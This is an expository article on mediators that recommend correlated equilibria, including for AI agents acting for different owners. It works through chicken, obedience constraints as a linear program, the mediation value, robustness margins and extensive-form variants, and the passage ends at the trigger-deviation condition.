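# AI mediators that recommend correlated equilibria

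## What a recommending mediator does

In game theory, a mediator is a person or program that helps independent decision-makers coordinate by sending each a private recommendation. It publishes a list of joint plans with a probability for each, draws one plan at random according to those probabilities, and tells each participant only their own part. Participants don't have to comply. If each does best by complying when the others do, the published probabilities form a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept that goes back to Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). In some games, such recommendations leave purely self-interested participants better off than any equilibrium in which they choose independently.

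The participants can be people or AI agents, programs that act on somebody's behalf. Companies already let such agents negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). A Yale analysis, described in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), put five leading models through 15,000 simulated negotiations to learn which does best when two agents bargain. A company that runs all the agents can settle a conflict among them itself, but agents like these have different owners. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed coordination protocol, covers the case in which two or more independent parties each have an agent and none has authority over the others' agents. The owners can then only reach an agreement, apply an arbitration policy they adopted beforehand, or use an arbiter they all accept, and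 some agents may have reasons to misreport what they know. An agent that acts for someone must also put that person's interests first, so, as *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) argues, it should cooperate only where both sides gain. One candidate for the arbiter is a mediator whose recommendations each agent would follow because doing so serves its owner.

### Games and their equilibria

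In game theory, a game consists of *players*, a set of *actions* open to each player, and a *payoff* to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number representing how much the player wants that outcome, for whatever reason. When all players choose once and simultaneously, a table of payoffs fully describes the game, which is called a *normal-form game*.

The standard example for mediators is the game of chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or go. The payoffs below come from Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the driver who picks the row.

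| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver does best by going while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. *Welfare*, the sum of the players' expected payoffs, is 12 if both swerve, 9 if exactly one does and 0 if both go.

A player's *strategy* can be a single action (a *pure* strategy) or a private lottery over actions (a *mixed* strategy). A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Checking each cell is enough to find the pure equilibria in chicken. If both drivers swerve, either could earn 7 rather than 6 by going, so the cell with the highest welfare is not an equilibrium. If both go, either could earn 2 rather than 0 by swerving. The two cells in which one driver goes and the other swerves are equilibria, because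 the driver who goes would fall from 7 to 6 by swerving, and the driver who swerves would fall from 2 to 0 by going. Each has a welfare of 9, split very unevenly.

In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. A driver will mix two actions only if they have the same expected payoff. If the other driver swerves with probability *p*, swerving yields 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p* and going yields 7*p*, which are equal at *p* = 2/3. When both drivers swerve with that probability, each expects 14/3, or about 4.67, and welfare is 28/3, about 9.33. This equilibrium splits welfare evenly, but the drivers crash one time in nine.

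The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which of the three equilibria two drivers will reach, and if each counts on their own favourite, they will collide. Aumann thought there was a more basic problem. A player has reason to do its part in a Nash equilibrium only if it believes the other player will do the same, and the other player has reason to do so only if it believes the same of the first. Aumann conceded that this will look circular to many people.

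An *extensive-form game* represents an interaction with several steps as a tree. At each branching point, either a player moves or chance does, with known probabilities, and the payoffs are at the ends of the branches. *Information sets* represent hidden information by grouping points in the tree that the player about to move cannot tell apart. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a very small example. Chance flips a coin, and a player then picks a side and earns 1 if the pick matches. A player who sees the coin has two separate decision points and can always earn 1. If the player does not see it, the two points form one information set, and the expected payoff is one half whatever the player does. Chicken can also be drawn as a tree in which one driver moves first. The second driver has not seen that move, so the second driver's two decision points form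 a single information set.

Most of the theory assumes *perfect recall*, which means that a player never forgets what it has observed and done. Formally, all the points in any one of a player's information sets share the same record of that player's past information sets and actions. People often violate this assumption. Garrido-Merchán points out that whether a program satisfies it depends on how the program is built, and that a language model has perfect recall until the interaction exceeds its context window.

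A pure strategy in a game tree is a complete plan, with one action for every information set the player might reach. The number of plans grows quickly with the number of information sets. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards and one-chip bets, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, and therefore 64 plans. The definition of Nash equilibrium stays the same, with plans in place of single actions.

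### Drawing a joint action and revealing it in parts

*Correlated Equilibria*, a set of lecture notes (Roth 2017), assigns payoffs to two drivers who meet at a crossing. A driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and if both go, each gets −100. In each pure equilibrium, one driver always gets 0. Real drivers do not choose at random, but in the mixed equilibrium each independently stops with probability 100/101. Both then have an expected payoff of 0, and there is still about one chance in ten thousand of a crash.

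Suppose a traffic light gives green to one road and red to the other, with each road getting green half of the time. A driver who sees red can infer that the other has green and will go, so stopping is better than crashing, which has a payoff of −100. A driver who sees green can infer that the other will stop, so going is better than waiting. Each driver's expected payoff is one half, and nobody crashes. Obeying the light is in each driver's interest as long as the other obeys, so no police are needed. The drivers could not achieve the same result with private lotteries, because if each goes some of the time, independently, both will sometimes go at once.

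A mediator is a traffic light for an arbitrary game. It works in four steps:

1. It announces a probability for every joint action, that is, for every combination of one action per player.
2. It draws one joint action with those probabilities.
3. It tells each player, privately, which action the draw assigned to that player.
4. The players choose. They may do as the mediator recommended or anything else.

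Garrido-Merchán, writing for programmers, describes a correlated equilibrium as using one call to a random number generator for all the players, instead of the one call per player in a Nash equilibrium.

In Aumann's own example, the game of chicken, the mediator puts probability 1/3 on both drivers swerving and 1/3 on each of the two cases in which one driver goes and the other swerves. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other has heard "swerve", and earns 7 by obeying against 6 by swerving. For a driver who hears "swerve", the other is equally likely to have heard "swerve" or "go", so obeying is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4, while going is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey. Each expects 5, so welfare is 10, more than in any of the three Nash equilibria.

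The mediator can raise welfare above that of any Nash equilibrium in chicken only if its messages are private. An ordinary traffic light in effect shows each driver both signals, since red for one road means green for the other. Used in chicken, it would send one driver through at a time, for an average of 4.5 each and a total welfare of 9, which is less than the drivers get by randomising independently. More generally, if all the players see the same random signal and nothing else, their actions after each signal must form a Nash equilibrium, so the result can only be an average of Nash equilibria. In chicken, no such average has a welfare above 9.33. The mediator exceeds that figure by sometimes telling both drivers to swerve, which works only if a driver told to swerve cannot tell whether the other was told the same. A driver who found out that both had been told to swerve would go instead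 and get 7.

Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* makes the same comparison with different payoffs. Each player's expected payoff is 2.5 if the two randomise separately, 3 if a public coin toss chooses between the two pure equilibria, and 3.33 if a mediator privately recommends a move to each.

The mediator has to keep the draw secret but make the probabilities public. A driver who hears "swerve" needs them to work out what the other driver is likely to have heard. If players hold different beliefs about the probabilities, both can expect to win even when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Aumann constructs such a game, in which both players follow their suggestions and each expects to win 3.

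### Where the idea came from

The original version had no mediator. According to Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, Aumann's aim in 1974 was to see what happens when players base their choices on events whose odds people may dispute, such as horse races and elections. Undisputed odds were a special case. In one of the 1974 examples, a device produces A, B or C with equal probability; the first player learns only whether the result was A, and the second only whether it was C. Each player has three actions, and the four corners of the payoff table are the chicken table above. By acting on their partial information, the players get 5 each, compared with 4.67 in the best Nash equilibrium. Forges and Ray trace the first use of the term "correlated equilibrium" to a different 1974 paper, by Robert Rosenthal.

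In 1987 Aumann gave a simpler definition of correlated equilibrium, in which chance "suggests" an action to each player and the player learns nothing else. This definition produces the same set of distributions over joint actions as his 1974 one, which let players receive private information of any kind. A mediator therefore only needs to recommend an action to each player, because more elaborate private signals would not sustain any additional patterns of play.

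The main theorem of the 1987 paper involves no device. If the players start from the same probabilities over everything that might happen, including their own choices, and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, then the distribution of their play is a correlated equilibrium. On this reading, the randomness is just each player's ignorance of what the others will do. The two readings share their mathematics, but the theorem describes how rational players with common starting beliefs behave, while a mediator has to be designed and run by someone and trusted by the players.

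Myerson stated the condition in terms of an explicit mediator, which selects a joint action and tells each player only its own part. The condition is that each player does best by following the mediator's recommendation if the others follow theirs. Myerson had come to this from the economics of organisations. In a 1982 paper of his, the head of an organisation collects confidential reports from subordinates and sends back private instructions. Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024) review and extend that paper in *Interacting mechanisms*, and point out that the head maximises their own utility function, which a benevolent mediator would not do.

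### Recommending, listening, paying and playing

The word "mediator" covers devices of very different strength, and it helps to sort them by what they are able to do.

The weakest kind of mediator only *recommends* actions. *Topics in Games, Learning, and Optimization*, lecture notes from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, describes it as a trusted referee that cannot force any player to follow its suggestions. An agent using such a mediator reveals nothing and gives up no control, but it must believe that the mediator draws the recommendations honestly and keeps the agent's recommendation private.

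A mediator may also receive reports from the players as the game goes on. Myerson studied a central mediator of this kind in *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986), where players may try to gain by manipulating their reports as well as their actions. Zhang and Sandholm, in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, stress that such a mediator also remembers the reports it receives.

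A mediator that can set rewards and penalties changes the game itself, because it alters the payoffs that made an agent want to disobey. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) describes a scheme that combines this power with others. The scheme takes confidential reports from several AI agents, sends them correlated private recommendations and sets their rewards.

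Finally, a mediator may *play* on an agent's behalf. *CoopEval* (2026) is a set of tests for language-model agents in social dilemmas. Each agent chooses whether to act for itself or delegate its move to a mediator, which counts the delegations and then plays the same action for everyone who delegated. The agent's owner has to trust such a mediator with the decision itself.

A mediator that only recommends lets each agent decide what to do, which limits the outcomes it can achieve. In chicken, it cannot get the drivers the welfare of 12 that they would have if both always swerved. If it always recommended swerving to both, each driver would know that the other had received the same recommendation, and would go instead.

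## Obedience constraints and the welfare they allow

In the game of chicken, a set of inequalities limits how often a mediator can get both drivers to swerve, with one inequality for each way a driver might disobey. The same kind of inequality determines what a mediator can achieve in any other game.

### The inequalities and the linear program

Let *μ* be the distribution that the mediator publishes. Pick one player, and write *μ*(*a*, *b*) for the probability that the mediator recommends action *a* to that player and the combination of actions *b* to everyone else. If *u* is the player's payoff, the *obedience constraint* for recommendation *a* and some alternative action *a′* is

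Σ *μ*(*a*, *b*) × [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a′*, *b*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over every combination *b*. Each term is the amount by which *a* beats *a′* when the others play *b*, multiplied by the probability of that draw. As Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out, dividing by the total probability of hearing *a* gives the expected payoff difference for a player who has just heard it. The division cannot change the sign, so it is simpler to leave it out, and the constraint is then linear in the probabilities. If the mediator never recommends *a*, every term is zero and the constraint holds automatically.

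A player with *m* actions has *m*(*m* − 1) such constraints, and a distribution is a correlated equilibrium exactly when it satisfies all the constraints of all the players. Welfare is linear in the probabilities too, because it is the sum of each joint action's total payoff multiplied by its probability. Finding the best correlated equilibrium is therefore a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem for which standard software exists. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), in *On the Value of Correlation*, and *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) both set it up in this way:

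- Choose a probability for every joint action so as to maximise expected welfare.
- No probability may be negative, and together they must add up to 1.
- Every obedience constraint of every player must hold.

Whoever runs the mediator can replace welfare with another linear objective, such as revenue, and the constraints stay the same.

### The shape of the feasible set

Each linear inequality keeps only the distributions on one side of a flat surface. Together, the finitely many inequalities define a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A mediator can therefore secretly toss a coin to choose between two correlated equilibria, and the result is also a correlated equilibrium.

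Every Nash equilibrium lies in this set. In a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently, so a player learns nothing about the others' actions from a recommendation. Every action the player might be told to take is already a best response to the others' strategies, so the player has no reason to disobey. Since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, the linear program always has a solution, and that solution is at least as good as the best Nash equilibrium. Conversely, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, note that a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent must be a Nash equilibrium. A mediator can therefore improve on the best Nash equilibrium only by correlating the players' actions.

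A linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope, possibly at several. Ashlagi and colleagues use a 1999 result by Peeters and Potters, which gives five corners for two-by-two games of the same type as chicken. With the payoffs used above, where a driver gets 6 if both swerve, 7 for going alone, 2 for swerving alone and 0 in a crash, the corners are:

| Corner | Both swerve | Only the first swerves | Only the second swerves | Both go | Welfare |
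|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pure equilibrium | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Second pure equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 9.33 |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Worst correlated equilibrium | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 7.2 |

The last row is worse than any Nash equilibrium, which matters if the mediator's operator is pursuing something other than welfare.

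### The best a mediator can do in chicken

To derive the figure of 10.5 by hand, let *x* be the probability that both drivers swerve, *y* that only the first swerves, *z* that only the second swerves, and *w* that both go.

If the first driver hears "swerve" and obeys, they lose 1 if the other swerves (6 instead of 7) and gain 2 if the other goes (2 instead of 0), so the constraint is 2*y* ≥ *x*. For the second driver it is 2*z* ≥ *x*. A driver who hears "go" and obeys gains 1 if the other swerves and loses 2 if the other goes, so the constraint is *z* ≥ 2*w* for the first driver and *y* ≥ 2*w* for the second.

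Adding the two "swerve" constraints gives *x* ≤ *y* + *z*, so the probability that both drivers swerve can't exceed the probability that exactly one does, and is therefore at most 1/2. Welfare is 12*x* + 9(*y* + *z*), and crashes add nothing, so the best choice is *w* = 0 and *x* = 1/2. The "swerve" constraints then require *y* and *z* to be at least 1/4 each, and since only 1/2 of the probability remains, both equal 1/4. Welfare is 6 + 4.5 = 10.5, and each driver's expected payoff is 5.25. Garrido-Merchán solves the linear program for the same game and gets the same maximum.

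It remains to check what a driver does after each recommendation:

- **"Go"** comes with probability 1/4. As in Aumann's example, obeying then earns 7 rather than 6.
- **"Swerve"** comes with probability 3/4. The other driver has heard "swerve" with probability 2/3 and "go" with probability 1/3. Obeying is worth (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 2) = 14/3, and going is worth 2/3 × 7, which is also 14/3.

A driver told to swerve is indifferent between swerving and going, so the obedience constraint *binds*, meaning it holds with equality at the optimum. This constraint limits welfare because if the mediator told both drivers to swerve any more often, a driver told to swerve would prefer to go. Maximising welfare usually makes at least one constraint bind, unless the joint action with the highest welfare is already an equilibrium.

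### What happens when the payoffs are slightly wrong

The mediator's operator has to know the payoffs to compute the distribution. Suppose the operator enters 7 as the payoff for going while the other driver swerves, but the true figure is 7.1. If a driver is told to swerve and expects the other to obey, obeying is worth 4.67 on average and going is worth 2/3 × 7.1, or 4.73, so the driver goes. If both drivers reason this way, they go whatever the mediator recommends and crash every time, so an error of 0.1 in a single payoff reduces welfare from 10.5 to 0. Drivers who anticipated each other's disobedience would settle on something else, but the mediator's plan would still fail.

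The operator can guard against such errors by requiring that obeying "swerve" be better than going by at least some margin *m*. The first driver's constraint becomes 2*y* − *x* ≥ *m*(*x* + *y*), and the second driver's changes in the same way. The best distribution still has no crashes, but the probability that both drivers swerve falls from 1/2 to (2 − *m*)/(4 + *m*). A margin of 0.1 lowers this probability to about 0.463 and welfare to about 10.39. With that margin, drivers would still obey despite the error that made them disobey the original plan, and would do so until the payoff for going alone reached nearly 7.16.

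This protection lowers welfare by only about 1%, but larger margins reduce it further. With a margin of 0.5, the best distribution is the one Aumann used, which puts probability 1/3 on each outcome except the crash and gives a welfare of 10. With a margin of 1.4, welfare falls to 9.33, which the drivers could match by randomising on their own.

*Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) derives the margin from the operator's uncertainty. It assumes the error in an agent's estimated gain from disobeying is normally distributed, and requires each obedience constraint to hold with a chosen probability. The margin is then 1.28 standard deviations for 90% confidence and 2.33 for 99%, so in chicken a margin of 0.1 gives 90% confidence if the standard deviation is about 0.08. The problem remains a linear program, but the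 set of permitted distributions shrinks.

They tested this in simulations of three queues of aircraft competing for two landing sites. A mediator that ignored its uncertainty produced plans with lower predicted costs, but agents often gained by deviating from them. With intermediate confidence levels, the agents' actual costs were 30–35% lower. Requiring too much confidence raised costs again, because the mediator had too few distributions left to choose from. The simulated errors had the same bell-shaped distribution that the method assumes, so the reduction could be smaller with other kinds of error.

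Im and colleagues also work out which payoffs are most worth measuring more precisely. The value of removing the uncertainty from a constraint is roughly the size of the uncertainty, times the probability of the recommendation, times the improvement from loosening the constraint slightly. In chicken, the last factor is zero for "go", because obeying "go" is a full point better than disobeying it, so an operator with a limited budget should spend it on finding out how the drivers compare their options after "swerve".

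Some games allow no margin. In rock-paper-scissors, the only correlated equilibrium has each player choosing at random and indifferent among all three actions, so no distribution makes obedience strictly better. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) treats margins and tolerances as values of one parameter. A negative value makes obedience strictly better and shrinks the set of equilibria. A positive value enlarges the set by admitting distributions in which players could gain a little by disobeying. Zhao and colleagues allow such a tolerance when they describe how people and AI models actually play, since neither satisfies every inequality exactly. If drivers in chicken ignored gains of up to 0.1 when told to swerve, a mediator could reach a welfare of about 10.62, though it would be relying on them to pass up a gain.

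### Games in which recommendations cannot help

An action is *strictly dominated* if some other action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Ashlagi and colleagues note that no correlated equilibrium recommends such an action. This follows from the obedience constraint, because if *a′* always beats *a*, every bracket in the sum is negative, and the sum can reach zero only if every probability in it is zero.

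The obedience constraints prevent a mediator from helping in the prisoner's dilemma. In Garrido-Merchán's version, two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A player told to cooperate gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. Neither player will obey "cooperate", so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. Its total welfare is 2, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. Private messages do not change this, because a player prefers to defect whatever it believes about the other. Getting the players to cooperate requires a stronger mediator, such as one to which they delegate their moves.

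Obedience constraints also rule out some actions that no single alternative always beats. *In Search of Lost Correlation* (Chambers, Cugnon de Sévricourt and Turansick, 2026) gives an example with three actions. Depending on the opponent's move, the first pays 9 or 0, the second pays 0 or 1, and the third always pays 0. Neither of the first two is better than the third in both cases. But a coin toss between them has an expected payoff of 4.5 or 0.5, which is always better than 0, so a mediator can never recommend the third action.

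More generally, if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, it must be a Nash equilibrium, and a mediator adds nothing. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg list several classes of such games, including games in which every player has a dominant action, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and almost all two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and total welfare is fixed. They also list games with a strictly concave *potential*, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player switches action. Some standard models of firms deciding how much to produce also have a unique correlated equilibrium.

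A game can have a unique correlated equilibrium without any dominant action. In Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's example, two drivers can each pay for parking or risk a fine at one of several spots on a circular road. An inspector starts at a random spot and fines only the first offender found. Suppose there are three spots, parking costs 10 and the fine is 25. If one driver parks illegally, the other can take the next spot along the inspector's route and be fined only one time in three, for an expected cost of 8.33, so paying is not dominant. But if either driver parks illegally, the two together lose at least 25, compared with 20 if both pay. Under any plan that sometimes recommends illegal parking, at least one driver therefore expects to lose more than 10 and would rather ignore the mediator and pay.

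*Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (2009) proves that if a game has a unique correlated equilibrium, so does every game with sufficiently similar payoffs.

### How much a mediator can add

Ashlagi and colleagues measure a mediator's benefit with the *mediation value*, the highest welfare in any correlated equilibrium divided by the highest welfare in any Nash equilibrium. In chicken it is 10.5/9.33, or 1.125. Their *enforcement value* is the highest welfare of any joint action divided by the highest welfare in any correlated equilibrium. It measures the welfare lost because the mediator can only recommend actions, not enforce them. In chicken it is 12/10.5, or about 1.14.

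Both ratios require nonnegative payoffs and depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff in chicken changes nobody's incentives, but it reduces the mediation value from 1.125 to 1.04. The mediation value also uses the best Nash equilibrium as its benchmark. Players without a mediator may fail to reach that equilibrium, in which case a mediator would help them more than this ratio shows.

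For two players with two actions each, the mediation value is at most 4/3. Ashlagi and colleagues show that this limit cannot be lowered, using a family of games similar to chicken whose values come arbitrarily close to 4/3. If one player has a third action, or if there is a third player, the value has no upper limit.

Their three-player example shows how this can happen. Each player has two actions, and in every Nash equilibrium all three players get 0. The mediator tosses one coin to choose the first player's action and another to choose between two pairs of actions for the second and third players. The second and third players can each infer what the other was told, while the first learns nothing about either. All three are willing to obey, and welfare is 4.25. Players who choose independently cannot reproduce this pattern. However, five of the six obedience constraints hold with equality,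 so this plan would be as sensitive to payoff errors as the best one in chicken. The unlimited mediation value also describes the most favourable games anyone could construct, not typical ones.

*Congestion games* are closer to practical problems such as sharing servers or roads. Players choose among facilities, and the payoff from each facility depends on how many players choose it. If extra users never raise a facility's payoff, a mediator cannot improve on the best Nash equilibrium when there are two players, but with three players and two facilities the mediation value is again unlimited. If payoffs also fall linearly with the number of users, the mediation value is at most about 1.618 for two facilities and any number of players. The largest value in the examples Ashlagi and colleagues give for such games is 1.125.

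A shorter version of the paper, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), contains the game behind that figure. Three players choose between two facilities. The first pays 24 to a single user, 12 each to two users and nothing to three, while the second always pays 8 to each user. Welfare is highest, at 40, when one player uses the first facility and two use the second. But this is not an equilibrium, because either player at the second facility could move to the first and get 12 instead of 8. The best Nash equilibrium has two players at the first facility and a welfare of 32. A mediator can choose with equal probability among the six arrangements that use both facilities. A player sent to the second facility then cannot tell whether one or two others are at the first. Moving would pay 12 if there is one and nothing if there are two. The expected payoff from moving is exactly 8, so the player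 gains nothing by it. The mediator achieves the best arrangement half of the time, and average welfare is 36.

The enforcement value has no upper limit, even in games with two players and two actions each. Ashlagi and colleagues prove this with versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which the welfare from mutual cooperation grows without limit but cooperating remains a dominated action.

### Which Nash equilibria correlation can improve

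The mediation value requires a calculation for each game. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) gives a test that hardly depends on the payoffs. Its main theorem is that a Nash equilibrium is a corner of the correlated-equilibrium polytope if and only if at most two players randomise in it. The theorem applies to *regular* equilibria, roughly those that shift only slightly when payoffs change slightly, and in almost all games every Nash equilibrium is regular.

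Corners matter because a linear objective reaches its maximum over the polytope at one of them. Any equilibrium that is not a corner can be improved on, unless the objective is constant along a whole face of the polytope.

A counting argument explains why the threshold is three when each player has two actions. With *n* players there are 2*n* obedience constraints, so a corner of the correlated equilibrium polytope gives positive probability to at most 2*n* + 1 joint actions. If all *n* players randomise independently, all 2*ⁿ* joint actions have positive probability. With two players that is 4 joint actions, which is within the limit of 5, but with three players it is 8, which exceeds the limit of 7. The harder part of the proof deals with players who randomise over different numbers of actions.

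Rudov and colleagues show that in almost all games, if three or more players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium has strictly higher welfare. If at least 8 + log₂ *n* of the *n* players randomise, some correlated equilibrium makes every player strictly better off. In a game with a million players, 28 are enough. The results do not establish how large the improvement is. The players do not always need a mediator to achieve it, because the better distribution may be another Nash equilibrium with less randomising, in which case they only need a way to agree on it.

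The test also doesn't show whether correlation can raise welfare in chicken. At most two drivers randomise in each of the game's three Nash equilibria, so all three are corners, yet the best correlated equilibrium gives higher welfare than any of them. A corner is the best equilibrium for some objective, but that objective need not be welfare.

Rudov and colleagues also construct games with many players in which a mediator does better than every Nash equilibrium. In one, each player either stays out and gets 0 or joins an activity that is worthwhile only if between about 15% and 85% of the others join, such as a protest that needs many people but not everyone. If a fraction *θ* joins, each participant gets 8*θ*(1 − *θ*) − 1. As the population grows, payoffs in every Nash equilibrium shrink towards 0, because people keep joining or leaving until joining is worth no more than staying out.

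The best mediator tells everyone to stay out 23% of the time. The rest of the time, it tells a randomly chosen 65% of the players to join. Players told to join know that turnout will be good and expect to earn 0.83 each. Players told to stay out don't know whether the activity is going ahead. Joining would earn them 0.83 if it is, but they would be alone and lose 1 if it isn't. The expected gain and loss balance exactly, so they obey. Average welfare is 0.41 per player, compared with 0.55 if a central authority could assign 60% of the players to join every time.

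## Recommendations in games with several moves

In a one-shot game, a player hears its recommendation and acts on it immediately. When a game has several steps, the mediator can either give each player a full plan before play starts or give it one recommendation at a time. The choice matters because a player who knows its later recommendations can use that knowledge to disobey earlier ones.

### Stopping or entering

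*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two players. Player 1 can stop and get a payoff of 5/4, or enter a game called "Bach or Stravinsky", in which both players simultaneously choose a concert. Player 1 prefers Bach and Player 2 prefers Stravinsky, but if they go to different concerts, both get nothing.

| | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
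|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the mediator recommends entering and then tosses a fair coin to decide which concert both players should attend. Once Player 1 has entered, both will obey, because a player who goes to the other concert alone gets 0. Player 1 therefore gets 3/2 on average by entering.

If the mediator names the concert only after Player 1 has entered, Player 1 enters, because it expects 3/2 from entering and would get 5/4 from stopping. Half of the time the mediator then recommends "Stravinsky", which gives Player 1 only 1, but Player 1 obeys because it can no longer stop.

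If the mediator reveals the full plan at the start, Player 1 knows which concert is recommended before deciding whether to enter. It enters if the concert is Bach and stops if it is Stravinsky, because stopping gives it 5/4 and Stravinsky gives it only 1. This raises its average payoff from 1.5 to 1.625, so the same recommendations no longer form an equilibrium.

No mediator that reveals full plans can get these players to the Stravinsky concert, since Player 1 would rather stop. A mediator that waits to reveal the concert can. If it picks Bach with probability *q*, entering is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* to Player 1, which is at least 5/4 when *q* is at least 1/4. The mediator can therefore pick Stravinsky up to three quarters of the time, which gives Player 2 an average of 1.75 instead of 1. Welfare is 3 at either concert, so the timing only affects how the players share it.

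### A password for job applicants

In other games, the timing also affects welfare. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, work through a game that comes from von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*. A job applicant is strong or weak with equal probability, and only the applicant knows which. The applicant sends either an eager or a generic cover letter. The company sees the letter and accepts or rejects the applicant. The letter itself costs nothing and has no effect on the payoffs, which are as follows, with the applicant's first:

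| | Company accepts | Company rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong applicant** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Weak applicant** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

Without a mediator, the letters are useless because weak applicants would also send whichever kind the company trusted more. The company gets 5 on average by accepting everyone and 6 by rejecting everyone, so it rejects everyone and welfare is 6. A mediator that reveals full plans in advance cannot improve on this.

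A mediator that waits until each player has to move before giving a recommendation can make the letter work like a password. It first tosses a coin to decide which kind of letter the company should accept. If the applicant is strong, the mediator recommends that letter. If the applicant is weak, the mediator tosses a second coin and recommends whichever letter comes up. When the letter arrives, the mediator tells the company to accept if it matches the first toss and to reject otherwise.

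Both the applicant and the company obey the mediator. A strong applicant gets the job by obeying and loses it by sending the other letter. A weak applicant doesn't know which letter will get the job, so each is worth 3. When the company is told to accept, the applicant is strong with probability 2/3, and accepting is worth 6.67 on average, compared with 6 for rejecting. When it is told to reject, it knows the applicant is weak. The applicant's expected payoff is 3.5 and the company's is 6.5, for a total welfare of 10.

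If the applicant saw the full plan, they would know which letter the mediator recommends to strong applicants. A weak applicant would send that letter, and the company would go back to rejecting everyone.

The scheme also fails if a weak applicant can convince the mediator that it is strong, because the mediator would then give that applicant the password. A mediator that gives advice step by step must ensure that players get only the recommendations for situations they have actually reached. In *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019) compare this to putting each recommendation in a sealed envelope that the player may open only at the information set it concerns.

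### Six kinds of equilibrium

Researchers have defined several versions of correlated equilibrium for extensive-form games. In all of them, the mediator draws a complete joint plan before play starts. The versions differ in what a player knows when it decides whether to obey, and in what it can do if it disobeys.

| Equilibrium | What the player knows when it decides | What it can do instead of obeying |
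|---|---|---|
| **Normal-form (NFCE)** | Its whole plan | Follow any other plan |
| **Extensive-form (EFCE)** | Its recommendations so far, including the current one | Play freely from here on, without further advice |
| **Agent-form (AFCE)** | Its recommendations so far, including the current one | Change this one action, then obey again |
| **Normal-form coarse (NFCCE)** | Only the published probabilities | Follow any plan, without advice |
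| **Extensive-form coarse (EFCCE)** | Its earlier recommendations, but not the current one | Play freely from here on, without further advice |
| **Agent-form coarse (AFCCE)** | Its earlier recommendations, but not the current one | Change this one action, then obey again |

The *normal-form correlated equilibrium* applies Aumann's definition directly, treating each complete plan as a single action. The *extensive-form correlated equilibrium* first appeared in a technical report, Forges and von Stengel (2002), *Computationally efficient coordination in game trees*. The 2008 paper is the standard reference. The *agent-form correlated equilibrium* treats each information set as if a separate agent controlled it. A player's agents share that player's payoffs but cannot plan a deviation together.

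In the three *coarse* versions, a player must commit to a recommendation before seeing it. In an NFCCE, the player commits to a whole plan once, before play starts. In an EFCCE, the player decides at each information set whether to commit to the recommendation for the next move only.

In a one-shot game, each player receives only one recommendation, so NFCE, EFCE and AFCE are the same as an ordinary correlated equilibrium. Their three coarse versions are also the same as each other.

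### Trigger deviations

To check whether a distribution is an EFCE, it is enough to consider one type of disobedience, the *trigger deviation*. It has three ingredients: an information set, one particular recommendation at that information set (the trigger), and a replacement plan for the rest of the game. The player then behaves as follows:

1. It obeys every recommendation until it reaches the chosen information set.
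2. If it hears the trigger there, it switches to the replacement plan and gets no more advice.
3. If it hears a different recommendation, or never reaches that information set, it obeys until the end.

A distribution is an EFCE exactly when no trigger deviation is profitable for any player. For a distribution *μ*, an information set *I*, a recommendation *a* and a replacement plan *d*, the condition is

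Σ *μ*(*s*) × [*u*(*s*) − *u*(*s*, *d*)] ≥ 0.

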